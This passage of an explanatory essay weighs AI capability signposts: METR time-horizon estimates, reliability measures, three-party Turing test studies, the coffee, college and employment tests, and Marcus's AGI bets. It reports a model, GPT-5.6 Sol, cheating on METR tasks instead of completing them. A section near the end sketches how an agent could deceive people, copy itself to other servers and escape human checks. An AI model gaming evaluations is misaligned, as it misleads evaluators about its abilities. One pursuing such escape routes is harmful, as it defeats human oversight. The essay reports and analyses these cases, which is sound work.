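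| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the first would put Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and the last would put it at nearly seven working weeks. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so it was not a neutral compromise. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

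METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, is the right one for judging whether a system can do a job as instructed. Someone worried about danger would also count breaking the test as a skill, though a different one from doing the task. The 270-hour figure measures neither skill, because it counts long programming jobs as successes when the model had avoided doing them. METR judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

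The harness, meaning the software around the model, can also affect a score. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own harness and 62.7% with a neutral one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

METR also had trouble measuring the best models. When it released its expanded suite in January, it acknowledged that few of the tasks were beyond them (METR, 2026), and it considers measurements above 16 hours on that suite unreliable. In November 2026 it published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the update as evidence that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure", a phrase from the full title of their *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information in reporting that models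 such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks of about a working week and that task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are secondhand and a poor basis for fine comparisons.

The update's results on tasks that require judgment were much weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 did reach "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, where models a year earlier had been clearly below it. A model can have a long time horizon on tasks that a program can grade and still have poor judgment about which work is worth doing.

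### Succeeding on every try

Another way to test dependability is to run the same task several times and give credit only if every attempt succeeds. Researchers write this as pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. The more forgiving pass@k needs only one success in k. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

pass^k = p^k  and  pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A system that succeeds on 90% of attempts gets eight in a row right 43% of the time (0.9^8). To get eight in a row right 90% of the time, it would need to succeed on about 98.7% of attempts. At 50% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in eight (pass@8) is 99.6%, while the chance of eight successes (pass^8) is 0.4%. Someone reporting only one of these numbers could make the same system look almost perfect or almost useless.

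Attempts on a real test are rarely this independent, because some tasks suit a system and others don't. In METR's example, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds on half its attempts at the mixed tasks, its average is still 50%, but pass^8 is about 34% and pass@8 about 66%, which removes most of the gap between the two measures.

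The same applies to the 90% system. If it always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, it succeeds eight times in a row on 90% of tasks, not 43%. Its users are also much better off if they can learn which tasks not to give it. Evaluators therefore need to run the tasks more than once to learn how dependable a system with a 90% average is.

Companies have started reporting scores of this kind. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) cites OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of spreadsheet and report analysis correctly on all five attempts. Its single-attempt accuracy must then be between 62.5%, if it is always right or always wrong on each question, and about 91%, if every question is equally hard for it. Even at 91%, a financial analyst would still need to check its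 work.

### Has reliability risen as fast as capability?

Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 general-assistant problems that involve browsing the web and handling files. The second, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, and they used only the 26 tasks that an earlier audit had found free of errors. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, introduced faults such as failed logins, and asked the agents how confident they were.

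The twelve measures cover consistency between runs, robustness to small changes, predictability (whether an agent can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety (whether the damage is limited when something goes wrong). Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose quickly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

The individual measures improved unevenly. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably, as did compliance with rules. The better calibration partly answers one of the skeptics' complaints, since Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a study in which language models confidently rated news sources on thin evidence where people held back. Consistency between runs hardly improved, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many agents coped well with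 technical faults but stumbled when someone phrased the same request differently, which matters for systems meant to replace people who take instructions.

How far this supports skeptics depends on the definition of consistency. Rabanser and colleagues define an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds either 90% or 10% of the time scores 0.64. When a model goes from never solving a hard task to solving it half the time, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0. Flat consistency is therefore partly what one would expect from models that are starting to solve harder problems.

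The measure was designed to test whether users can predict what an agent will do. An employer would call an agent dependable only if it were both consistent and accurate, and dependability in that sense can improve a lot while this score stays the same. The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each. It supports the conclusion that higher accuracy doesn't automatically bring consistency, but not the conclusion that AI agents are hardly more dependable than they were in 2024.

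Figures from actual work suggest that agents are becoming more dependable but still fail often. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

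Naam calculates from such company data that the 80% horizon on real internal tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favor for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. He puts the METR-style estimate at 33 times the OpenAI figure. That estimate is extrapolated from a general capability index, and some of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, who can take several times as long as someone who knows it well. Still, METR's tasks are tidy and self-contained, and an agent with an 80% horizon of 9 to 16 minutes on ordinary work is far from one that a company could leave alone for a day.

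## Have language models passed the Turing test, and what does that show?

Language models have passed a standard version of the Turing test, the oldest signpost in this dispute. In the best-known experiment, people chatted with a person and a machine at the same time, and they picked the machine as the human 73% of the time. This result doesn't show that machines have reached human-level intelligence, as many people once expected it would, and some of the reasons were known long before any machine passed.

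### Turing's game and his forecast

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing described a parlor game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden man and woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man pretends to be the woman. Turing proposed replacing the man with a machine and asking whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the version most researchers now treat as standard, a machine and a person both try to convince the interrogator that they are human. The machine passes if the interrogator does no better than chance at telling them apart.

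Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a separate forecast, though people often quote it as the test's pass mark. Fooling 30% of interrogators would fulfill the forecast, but passing the test takes about 50%.

Many researchers have used an easier two-party form, in which the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. In 2023 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran a public version online. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4, with its best prompt, convinced interrogators it was human in 49.7% of games, while people did so in 66%. In a controlled follow-up, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from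 a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), the figures were 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for people.

The title of the follow-up overstates the result. Interrogators were near chance when judging GPT-4, but they still judged real people to be human noticeably more often. The two-party form also has no natural pass mark, because an interrogator who calls everyone human will pass any machine. The three-party form avoids this by making the interrogator choose between a person and a machine. In earlier three-party studies, interrogators correctly identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

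### The three-party experiments

Jones and Bergen first reported their three-party results in a March 2025 preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added a longer experiment. The two original experiments had 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a site that pays research participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had up to five minutes to message both witnesses on a split screen and then chose one as the human. The 1,023 games had a median of eight messages.

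The AI witnesses were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. Some of the language models got only a basic prompt, which told them they were in a Turing test and gave them the game's instructions and some recent news. Others also got a persona, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. In the 15-minute experiment, 205 Prolific workers played 396 games, with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine over the person.

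| AI witness | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona | not tested | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | not tested |
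| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | not tested |

All three models given the persona passed. The study included ELIZA to check that the interrogators were paying attention, since a machine would also score 50% if everyone guessed at random. GPT-4o's low score is weak evidence of what it can do, because it was tested without the persona. When it had a persona in the two-party test, it convinced 77% of its partners that it was human.

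The table also shows that Turing's forecast set a low standard. Averaged over both groups, GPT-4.5 and LLaMA met it without being told to adopt a persona. Among Prolific workers, a program from the 1960s came within three percentage points of meeting it.

Extra time may have helped the interrogators a little. Among Prolific workers, LLaMA's score fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA's from 27% to 17% when the games became longer, though with so few games either drop could be due to chance. Even with fifteen minutes, they still could not reliably tell LLaMA or GPT-5 from a human.

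### Other versions of the test

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, preregistered a prediction that a model would do worse in Finnish, which has far less training data than English and a colloquial form that differs a lot from the written language. Their prediction was wrong. In 36 games against GPT-5.2, judges were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but judges typically asked only about five questions because each judge was also answering someone else's questions.

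This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The study counted any result not significantly different from chance as a pass, which is easy to get with only 36 judges. By a rough calculation, its data are compatible with judges being right about two-thirds of the time. The study also didn't include a weak program like ELIZA for comparison, and its software gave the model the length of the human's answer so that the model could match it.

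Judges did better when they compared whole group discussions, some written by people and some generated by models. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which used GPT-4o and a smaller LLaMA model, they identified the human conversation 61% of the time. The largest recent study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges on six tasks, including conversation, image captioning and word association. It found that the gap between models and humans had narrowed but not closed.

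Jones and Bergen suggest that future studies try expert interrogators, conversations lasting hours, payment for correct answers, and practice with feedback. Experts might not do much better, since people who knew more about language models were no more accurate in the three-party experiments. In the 2023 online test, though, both knowledge and practice helped.

### What the judges were looking for

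The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing anything the model knew or could work out. Jones and Bergen chose it after trying five prompts on seven models, so 73% is peak performance. They argue that using a persona doesn't undermine the pass, because every program needs instructions and a model with none would admit to being an AI. That seems right if the question is whether a machine can pass, but the size of the effect suggests that the test depends heavily on conversational style.

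Bergen also suggested, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do so. The Finnish study gives some reason to think this limitation is temporary. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to GPT-5.2 and asked it for a suitable prompt. It wrote one that called for short answers, small hesitations, forgotten details and no lists, and they used that prompt in every game.

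Interrogators mostly made small talk (61% of games) or asked about feelings, opinions and experiences (50%). Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined. Not knowing something any AI should know was one of the best clues that a witness was human. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or tried standard tricks for getting a model to ignore its instructions, but few people did either.

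Interrogators judged ELIZA, a crude program from the 1960s, to be human 23% of the time. Several said they chose it because it seemed sarcastic or too rude to be an AI, which suggests they were comparing each witness with their idea of a modern chatbot as polite and well informed. Gullibility or carelessness could also explain some of the 23%.

The Finnish judges made a similar mistake. In 23 assessments they took colloquial language as a sign of a human author, and they were right in only two. If a judge treats slang as a sign of a human, a machine may win just by using more slang than the real person. This is a problem for Jones and Bergen's argument that, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person, superficial tricks cannot be enough to win.

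Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, so an interrogator who always chose the opposite of her first impression would have been right 73% of the time. Strictly speaking, then, GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from people, because interrogators were noticing a real difference and misreading it. Jones and Bergen reply that some people also come across as more human than others, and that the real participants might have matched the model if someone had told them to play a slangy 19-year-old too. But the score could fall quickly if interrogators learn what the difference means.

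### Why the result doesn't settle the Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that encourages long-term thinking, administers the bet. The rules, set out in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), require a much stricter test than five minutes of chat.

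A committee with one member for each side and one neutral member picks three judges and three human "foils". Accounts of the bet sometimes assume expert judges, but the rules leave the choice to the committee. Each judge interviews the computer and each of the three people for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews per trial. The candidates may invent life stories. The computer must meet two conditions:

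- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- The judges rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the three people.

Even a person could fail the first condition. In Jones and Bergen's 2024 test, interrogators recognized real people as human 67% of the time. At that rate, and with independent judges, a real person would fail about one time in four, though two hours of conversation should help judges recognize them. The second condition is harder. If judges ranked the computer no differently from the people, it would meet that condition only a little more than half the time. A session has at least three trials, and the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. But Kurzweil needs only one successful session, and he can call for sessions before 2029 if he raises the money.

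The two-hour interview that Kurzweil's bet requires is eight times as long as the longest conversation in Jones and Bergen's experiments, and nobody has yet run that test. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

The bettors' reasons have held up less well than their rules. Kapor's essay *Why I Think I Will Win* stressed that people have bodies and that emotion is at least as basic to them as thought. Kurzweil agreed that emotion was the hard part. In *Kurzweil debate on consciousness* (2017), he called it the cutting edge of human intelligence and said that a machine good only at theorems and investing would fail. Yet the models did well when interrogators asked about feelings and experiences, probably because people have written so much about both. That counts against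 Kapor's reasons for expecting a machine to fail and Kurzweil's reason for thinking that a pass would mean so much.

### Did the goalposts move?

Proponents sometimes complain that skeptics respected the Turing test until a machine passed it. Many people did respect it. The foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2008) describes the test as an intended "conversation-stopper" that would surely satisfy the skeptics. The rules of the 2002 bet also treat passing as demonstrating human-level intelligence.

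But the main objections to the test are decades old. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room and following a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. People outside would think he was fluent, though he would understand nothing. A year later the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a given length and looks up its next line. It would pass the test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Block's argument shows that good conversation alone can't prove intelligence. It doesn't show how language models work, because they don't store every sensible conversation, and no real machine could.

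Neither thought experiment helps much in judging how dangerous an AI system is. Searle's room gives the right answers, and a system that planned and acted as well as a person would be just as dangerous even if it understood nothing.

A more practical objection is that people are poor judges. Jones and Bergen trace it to the philosopher Keith Gunderson in 1964 and to two AI researchers, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, in 1995. ELIZA's score partly supports it. The demand for long interviews is also old. Kurzweil and Kapor wrote it down in 2002, and Kurzweil held to it in 2014, when the organizers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he rejected the claim, although accepting it would have helped him win his bet with Kapor.

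Other complaints appeared only after the models had passed. BGR's *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans* objected that the test is subjective and yields only a yes or no, which was also true of Turing's original design. On the prediction market *AGI When?*, one user dismissed the participants as "not exactly smart", and another defined a high-quality test as one with AI experts as judges and people with science doctorates as the human contestants. A new test could reasonably address these complaints, but they are weak grounds for denying that the models passed the old one.

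The best defense of the skeptics is that fluent imitation turned out to be separable from other abilities. GPT-4.5 was the most convincing imitator in these experiments but did far worse than people on Chollet's ARC puzzles, so a system can pass the test while lacking an important ability. GPT-4o with the basic prompt did no better than ELIZA, though it could write working programs and ELIZA could not, so a system can also fail despite having many abilities. Skeptics who changed their minds about the test for this reason were learning from evidence that nobody could have presented so clearly in 1950.

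The defense also weakens the tests skeptics propose now, because those tasks may turn out not to require general intelligence either. If holding a human conversation didn't require it, following the plot of a new film may not. Each time skeptics explain a success this way, there is less reason to trust their next claim that some task needs a new method.

Passing a five-minute Turing test provides almost no evidence either way in today's dispute, because someone who thinks language models are fluent but narrow would have expected it about as confidently as a proponent. It would have been stronger evidence in 2002, because people like Kapor doubted that machines could manage this kind of conversation at all.

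The result is more informative about misuse. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models", and Bergen points out that many people would like bots that can talk strangers into giving up their social security numbers. A scammer doesn't have to fool an expert or keep up the deception for two hours, and in these experiments neither age, education, nor frequent chatbot use reliably helped people spot the machine.

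## Can any system pass the coffee test, the college test or the employment test?

The coffee test requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's home, the college test to earn a university degree, and the employment test to do the jobs people do for pay. Writing style helps much less in these tests than in the Turing test, where GPT-4.5 did best when it wrote like a slangy young introvert. By late 2026, the best published robot results still fell well short of passing the coffee test. Language models could pass many demanding exams, but exams are only part of the college test. The employment test is so broad that even progress on it is hard to measure.

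### Coffee in a stranger's kitchen

The coffee test began as a prediction by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who said in a 2007 ABC News interview, *Three Minutes With Steve Wozniak*, that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee, never." He thought the task draws on 10 or 20 years of human learning, including how to open a door properly and how to turn back after going the wrong way. He has been more hopeful elsewhere, and Assembly Magazine reports that he challenged entrepreneurs to build a robot that could walk into his house and brew a perfect cup.

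Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, turned the remark into a full procedure. The robot starts outside a typical house or apartment. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection to the team and no special knowledge of robots. The robot has to knock or ring, explain itself, find the kitchen and everything it needs to make coffee, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. It should also cope with knocking on the wrong door, and know that a drip pot works without its top but a percolator doesn't.

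The coffee test is meant to isolate the ability to combine vision, language, movement and planning when nobody has set up the problem in advance. Adams and colleagues thought a ten-year-old could pass it in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice. They also thought cheating would be extremely difficult, because the only economical way to build such a robot would be to give it general learning skills. That may have been true in 2012, but a company that can collect data from a great many kitchens might now build a robot that makes good coffee and can do little else, much as chess programs could only play chess.

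The coffee test procedure doesn't specify a required success rate. A robot that made one cup in one house would refute Wozniak's "never", but the comparison with a ten-year-old implies a much higher standard. Traders on a small prediction market, *Will a robot be created that is capable of passing Steve Wozniak's...*, at one point gave a 56% chance that some robot would pass before 2029.

### What robots can do in unfamiliar homes

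The strongest result comes from the California company Figure. In September 2026 it reported that its humanoid robots, controlled by a neural network called Helix 2.5, had completed 56% of trials in 30 homes excluded from the training data. The chores were tidying a living room, folding towels and making beds, and a trial succeeded only if the robot finished the whole task. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* says the robots worked without direct human intervention and could recover from mistakes. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* says they had learned the chores elsewhere.

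None of the chores was making coffee, the figures are the company's own, and a 56% success rate is far below what most households would accept. Still, an otherwise comparable model without pre-training on Figure's dataset of human behavior finished only 9% of trials. That gain from pre-training should surprise anyone who thinks these networks work only very close to their training examples, although the new homes still contained familiar kinds of objects, such as towels.

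Robots have had more mixed results in kitchen work. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot model that can follow instructions for kitchen appliances it has never used. The company calls this the "first signs" of recombining old skills to solve new problems. The model operates an espresso machine about as well as an earlier model the company had tuned for the job. In an early experiment with an air fryer, it succeeded only 5% of the time, but the rate rose to 95% after researchers spent about half an hour rewording the instructions, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain*. In the coffee test, a householder who doesn't know which wording works would give the instructions.

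*SLA* (2026) tested another model in a simulated kitchen, with 150 attempts at each task. The model closed a drawer in 97% of attempts and turned on a microwave in 93%, but it placed a mug at the coffee machine in only 25% and served the mug in 61%. If success at those last two steps were independent, the model would complete both about 16% of the time, without having to find the coffee.

Results also depend heavily on the model. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) tested models on four real tasks, such as folding shorts and cleaning a dish. Physical Intelligence's older π0 succeeded about 72% of the time in familiar conditions and about 60% with unfamiliar objects. Two other general-purpose models succeeded only about 13% of the time, even in familiar conditions.

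Some home robots rely on remote human operators. 1X is taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid, and planned to start US deliveries in 2026. The Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO in October 2025, and the robot completed no tasks on its own, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it the whole time. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water in an early press trial, and that it will do only basic chores alone for early owners. A 1X employee can take over remotely for the rest, and 1X blocks all cooking at first. A robot controlled by a remote operator would not show that an AI system can pass the coffee test.

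### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, has scored his own dated predictions every year since 2018. One is about a robot that can get around almost any US home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps, which is less than the coffee test requires. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035.

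*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reported that no such demonstration had happened. Some wheeled robots navigate homes impressively but can't handle a single step. Brooks repeated the verdict in a mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, and complained that the "homes" in humanoid videos were movie sets with wide walkways and nobody around. Figure's trial addresses part of that complaint, since it took place in real homes. It is much less clear that the trial meets his prediction, because none of the three chores obviously requires climbing a step.

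Brooks separates demonstrations from products because a demonstration can hide how much people are helping. His best example is Waymo's driverless taxis, which sometimes ask remote staff for guidance. Occasional requests seem trivial with one machine, but many at once can stop a large fleet. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, so many cars asked for confirmation at the same time that replies were delayed, and stationary cars blocked intersections.

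Brooks has already declared two of his predictions correct: that no robot would be deployed before 2028 to give elderly people several kinds of physical help, and that none would be deployed by then to carry packages from a van into a house. He also predicts that deployable robot hands will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

Brooks's record is good, but it looks better than it is because a "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if something arrives early. He more or less admits this about his predictions for people on Mars, which he now considers wildly optimistic but still expects to mark as "not wrong". His prediction for dexterous hands is riskier because it also has a latest date, 2040. He also has a commercial interest in a different approach, since his company Robust.AI sells wheeled warehouse robots.

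In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Gary Marcus made the related forecast that home humanoids would be "all demo and very little product" that year. That looks about right so far, though he didn't say how much product would prove him wrong.

### What the developers reply

Robot makers mostly concede that their robots are limited now but argue that they will improve. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that 1X describes remote operation as a short-term measure, because the sessions produce the training data that NEO needs to work alone. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said NEO would do most tasks by itself later in 2026, though not very well at first.

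Physical Intelligence quotes a customer who saw success rates rise with each new model and less fatigue among its "remote intervention team". The improvement is encouraging, but the customer still relies on people to intervene. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how Physical Intelligence opened its models to outside robot makers in October 2026. Those customers upload their own data and fine-tune a model for their application. This is a sensible way to get a robot working in one warehouse, but the coffee test requires a robot to work in a house it has no data from. Human interventions per hour across a whole fleet would be a better signpost than another video.

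### When the hardware is to blame

A robot might spill the coffee because its hands are clumsy, because the model controls them badly, or because the model misunderstood the request. Only the last two are failures of the model. One way to check the hardware is to have a person operate the same robot. If the person succeeds where the model fails, the hardware was good enough.

Physical Intelligence compared its π0.7 model with human operators controlling the same two-armed industrial robot. The model folded T-shirts with 80% success, though the company had no folding data for that robot. The company says experienced operators did about as well when they first tried the task on it (The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*), so the model was not obviously what limited performance on that task. For the home robot NEO, the model may be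 the main limitation. Vargas (2026) reports in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO's newer hands have touch sensing and force control but that it still lacks reliable autonomy.

Brooks blames robots' training as well as their hands. He argues that companies collect the wrong data and largely ignore forces and inertia, treating robots as "just apps with legs and arms". If he is right, more data of the same kind won't produce a good household robot. That would be a serious objection to extending the current paradigm to robots, but not to using it for agents that work entirely through a computer. Brockman's definition of AGI, for example, covers only tasks done on a computer, so he could be right about AGI even if robots still couldn't make coffee.

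Failure at the coffee test is weak evidence against language-model methods, since many proponents also expect robots to lag. Reliable success in unfamiliar homes would be more informative, because skeptics who expect AI to produce only narrow tools predict that it won't happen.

### Passing exams and earning a degree

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed the robot college student test. According to *Possible explanations for the slow progress of AI research* (2019), a machine must enroll in a university, pass the same classes as human students, and obtain a degree. This tests whether it can learn many subjects over a long period in a setting designed for people.

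Exams cover only part of what these tests require. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored highly on the bar exam, the Graduate Record Exam and several Advanced Placement tests. A student with such scores has usually learned the subject and can use it elsewhere, but a model may have seen the same or very similar questions in its training data. In a chapter for the OECD, Ernest Davis warns that tests made for humans can mislead in this way because their designers wanted to distinguish between people.

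Even if a model passed honestly on unseen questions, that wouldn't show it had learned anything at college, because it might have been able to pass on the first day. A related test by Adams and colleagues, who include Goertzel, addresses this problem better. An agent would join a real high school class through a virtual classroom on a screen. It would start with a few basic concepts and learn to solve a textbook's problems using the methods taught in that textbook. Evaluators would also judge how it approached problems, how it got on with other students and whether its presence affected their learning. The agent wouldn't need to see, hear or walk, because software or hidden staff could convert the classroom into symbols for it.

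To pass Goertzel's version of the college test, a system would have to keep up with coursework and deadlines for years without a person guiding it. A university would also have to admit it and let it graduate, so if few machines earned degrees, that would be only weak evidence that they lacked the ability.

### What share of jobs could a machine do?

Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer at Stanford, proposed the employment test in 2005. People often shorten it to doing one economically important job as well as a person, but Nilsson wanted to measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. In a passage that Adams and colleagues quote, he argued for general-purpose systems that can learn any of thousands of jobs, instead of a special machine for each. The ability he wanted to isolate was being teachable. Written out, the fraction is:

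F = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here p is 1 if a machine can do a given occupation acceptably and 0 if it can't. The weight w is the number of people in that occupation, or 1 for every occupation. Suppose an economy has ten occupations and 100 workers, and machines can do four occupations that employ 70 of them. F is 70% when occupations are weighted by number of workers, but 40% when they all have the same weight.

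Calculating F directly would mean giving machines work trials in hundreds of occupations, which is probably why people cite partial measures instead, such as tests of agents on paid remote work. Those measures can be very different from F. If every job consists of 20 tasks and a machine can do 19 of the tasks in each job, it can do 95% of the tasks but none of the jobs. The list of jobs also needs a fixed date. Otherwise, fully automated jobs would disappear from the list, and F could stay low no matter how much work machines took over.

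F also doesn't measure the generality that Nilsson cared about. Market Business News cites a count of five million industrial robots at work in 2025, and enough special-purpose machines could raise F substantially. Even a humanoid robot can do narrow work. In a ten-month pilot at a BMW plant, Figure's older robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly 72 an hour. The work was useful, but it was a single task, and BMW added safety barriers around the robot.

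### Danger without a body

An agent could fail all three tests and still be dangerous. It doesn't need hands to break into computers, deceive people or copy itself to another server. The coffee test forbids anyone to help the robot physically, but outside the test an agent could pay people to do physical work or trick them into it, so failing the test offers almost no reassurance about these dangers.

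Physical ability matters more for whether an agent could operate entirely without people. Power stations and data centers need repairs, and an agent that relied on human workers for them would be vulnerable if those workers found out what it was doing and stopped. Robots that could dependably do unfamiliar physical work would remove that check. Having a robot make coffee in a stranger's kitchen is a small, fairly safe way to find out how close robots are to doing such work.

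## What did skeptics bet on for 2027 to 2029, and how do the bets stand?

In 2022 Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet that included a harder version of the coffee test, cooking competently in a stranger's kitchen. Musk had just tweeted that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Marcus (2022), in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, replied with five tasks, which he had worked out with Ernest Davis. He staked $100,000 and said that anything deserving the name AGI would have to manage at least three of them:

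- watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, or by talking with a non-expert
- convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check

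Three days later, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) reported in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* that other experts had joined in and raised the pool to $500,000. Musk didn't reply.

Musk also ignored two later offers of $1 million. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against it, and his open letter to Musk, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, reported that an investor had proposed raising the stake to $10 million. On 31 August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, called this the old forecast with the date pushed back two years. Musk's silence isn't evidence about AI, since he could have many reasons for ignoring a critic.

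### What Brundage needs in order to win

Miles Brundage did take a bet with Marcus. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agreed on ten tasks. If a panel of judges finds that AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. They left out the cooking task because they didn't want the result to depend on advances in hardware.

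| Task | Words that set the standard |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film | know when to laugh, summarize without making anything up |
| Understand a new novel | "reliably" answer questions, beyond the literal text |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | New York Times quality, no "obvious hallucinations" |
| Learn a new video game | "almost any" game, within minutes or hours |
| Write legal briefs | persuasive, no invented cases |
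| Write over 10,000 lines of code | "reliably", "bug-free" |
| Write books, both fiction and nonfiction | "Pulitzer-caliber", little or no human involvement |
| Write screenplays | "Oscar-caliber", little or no human involvement |
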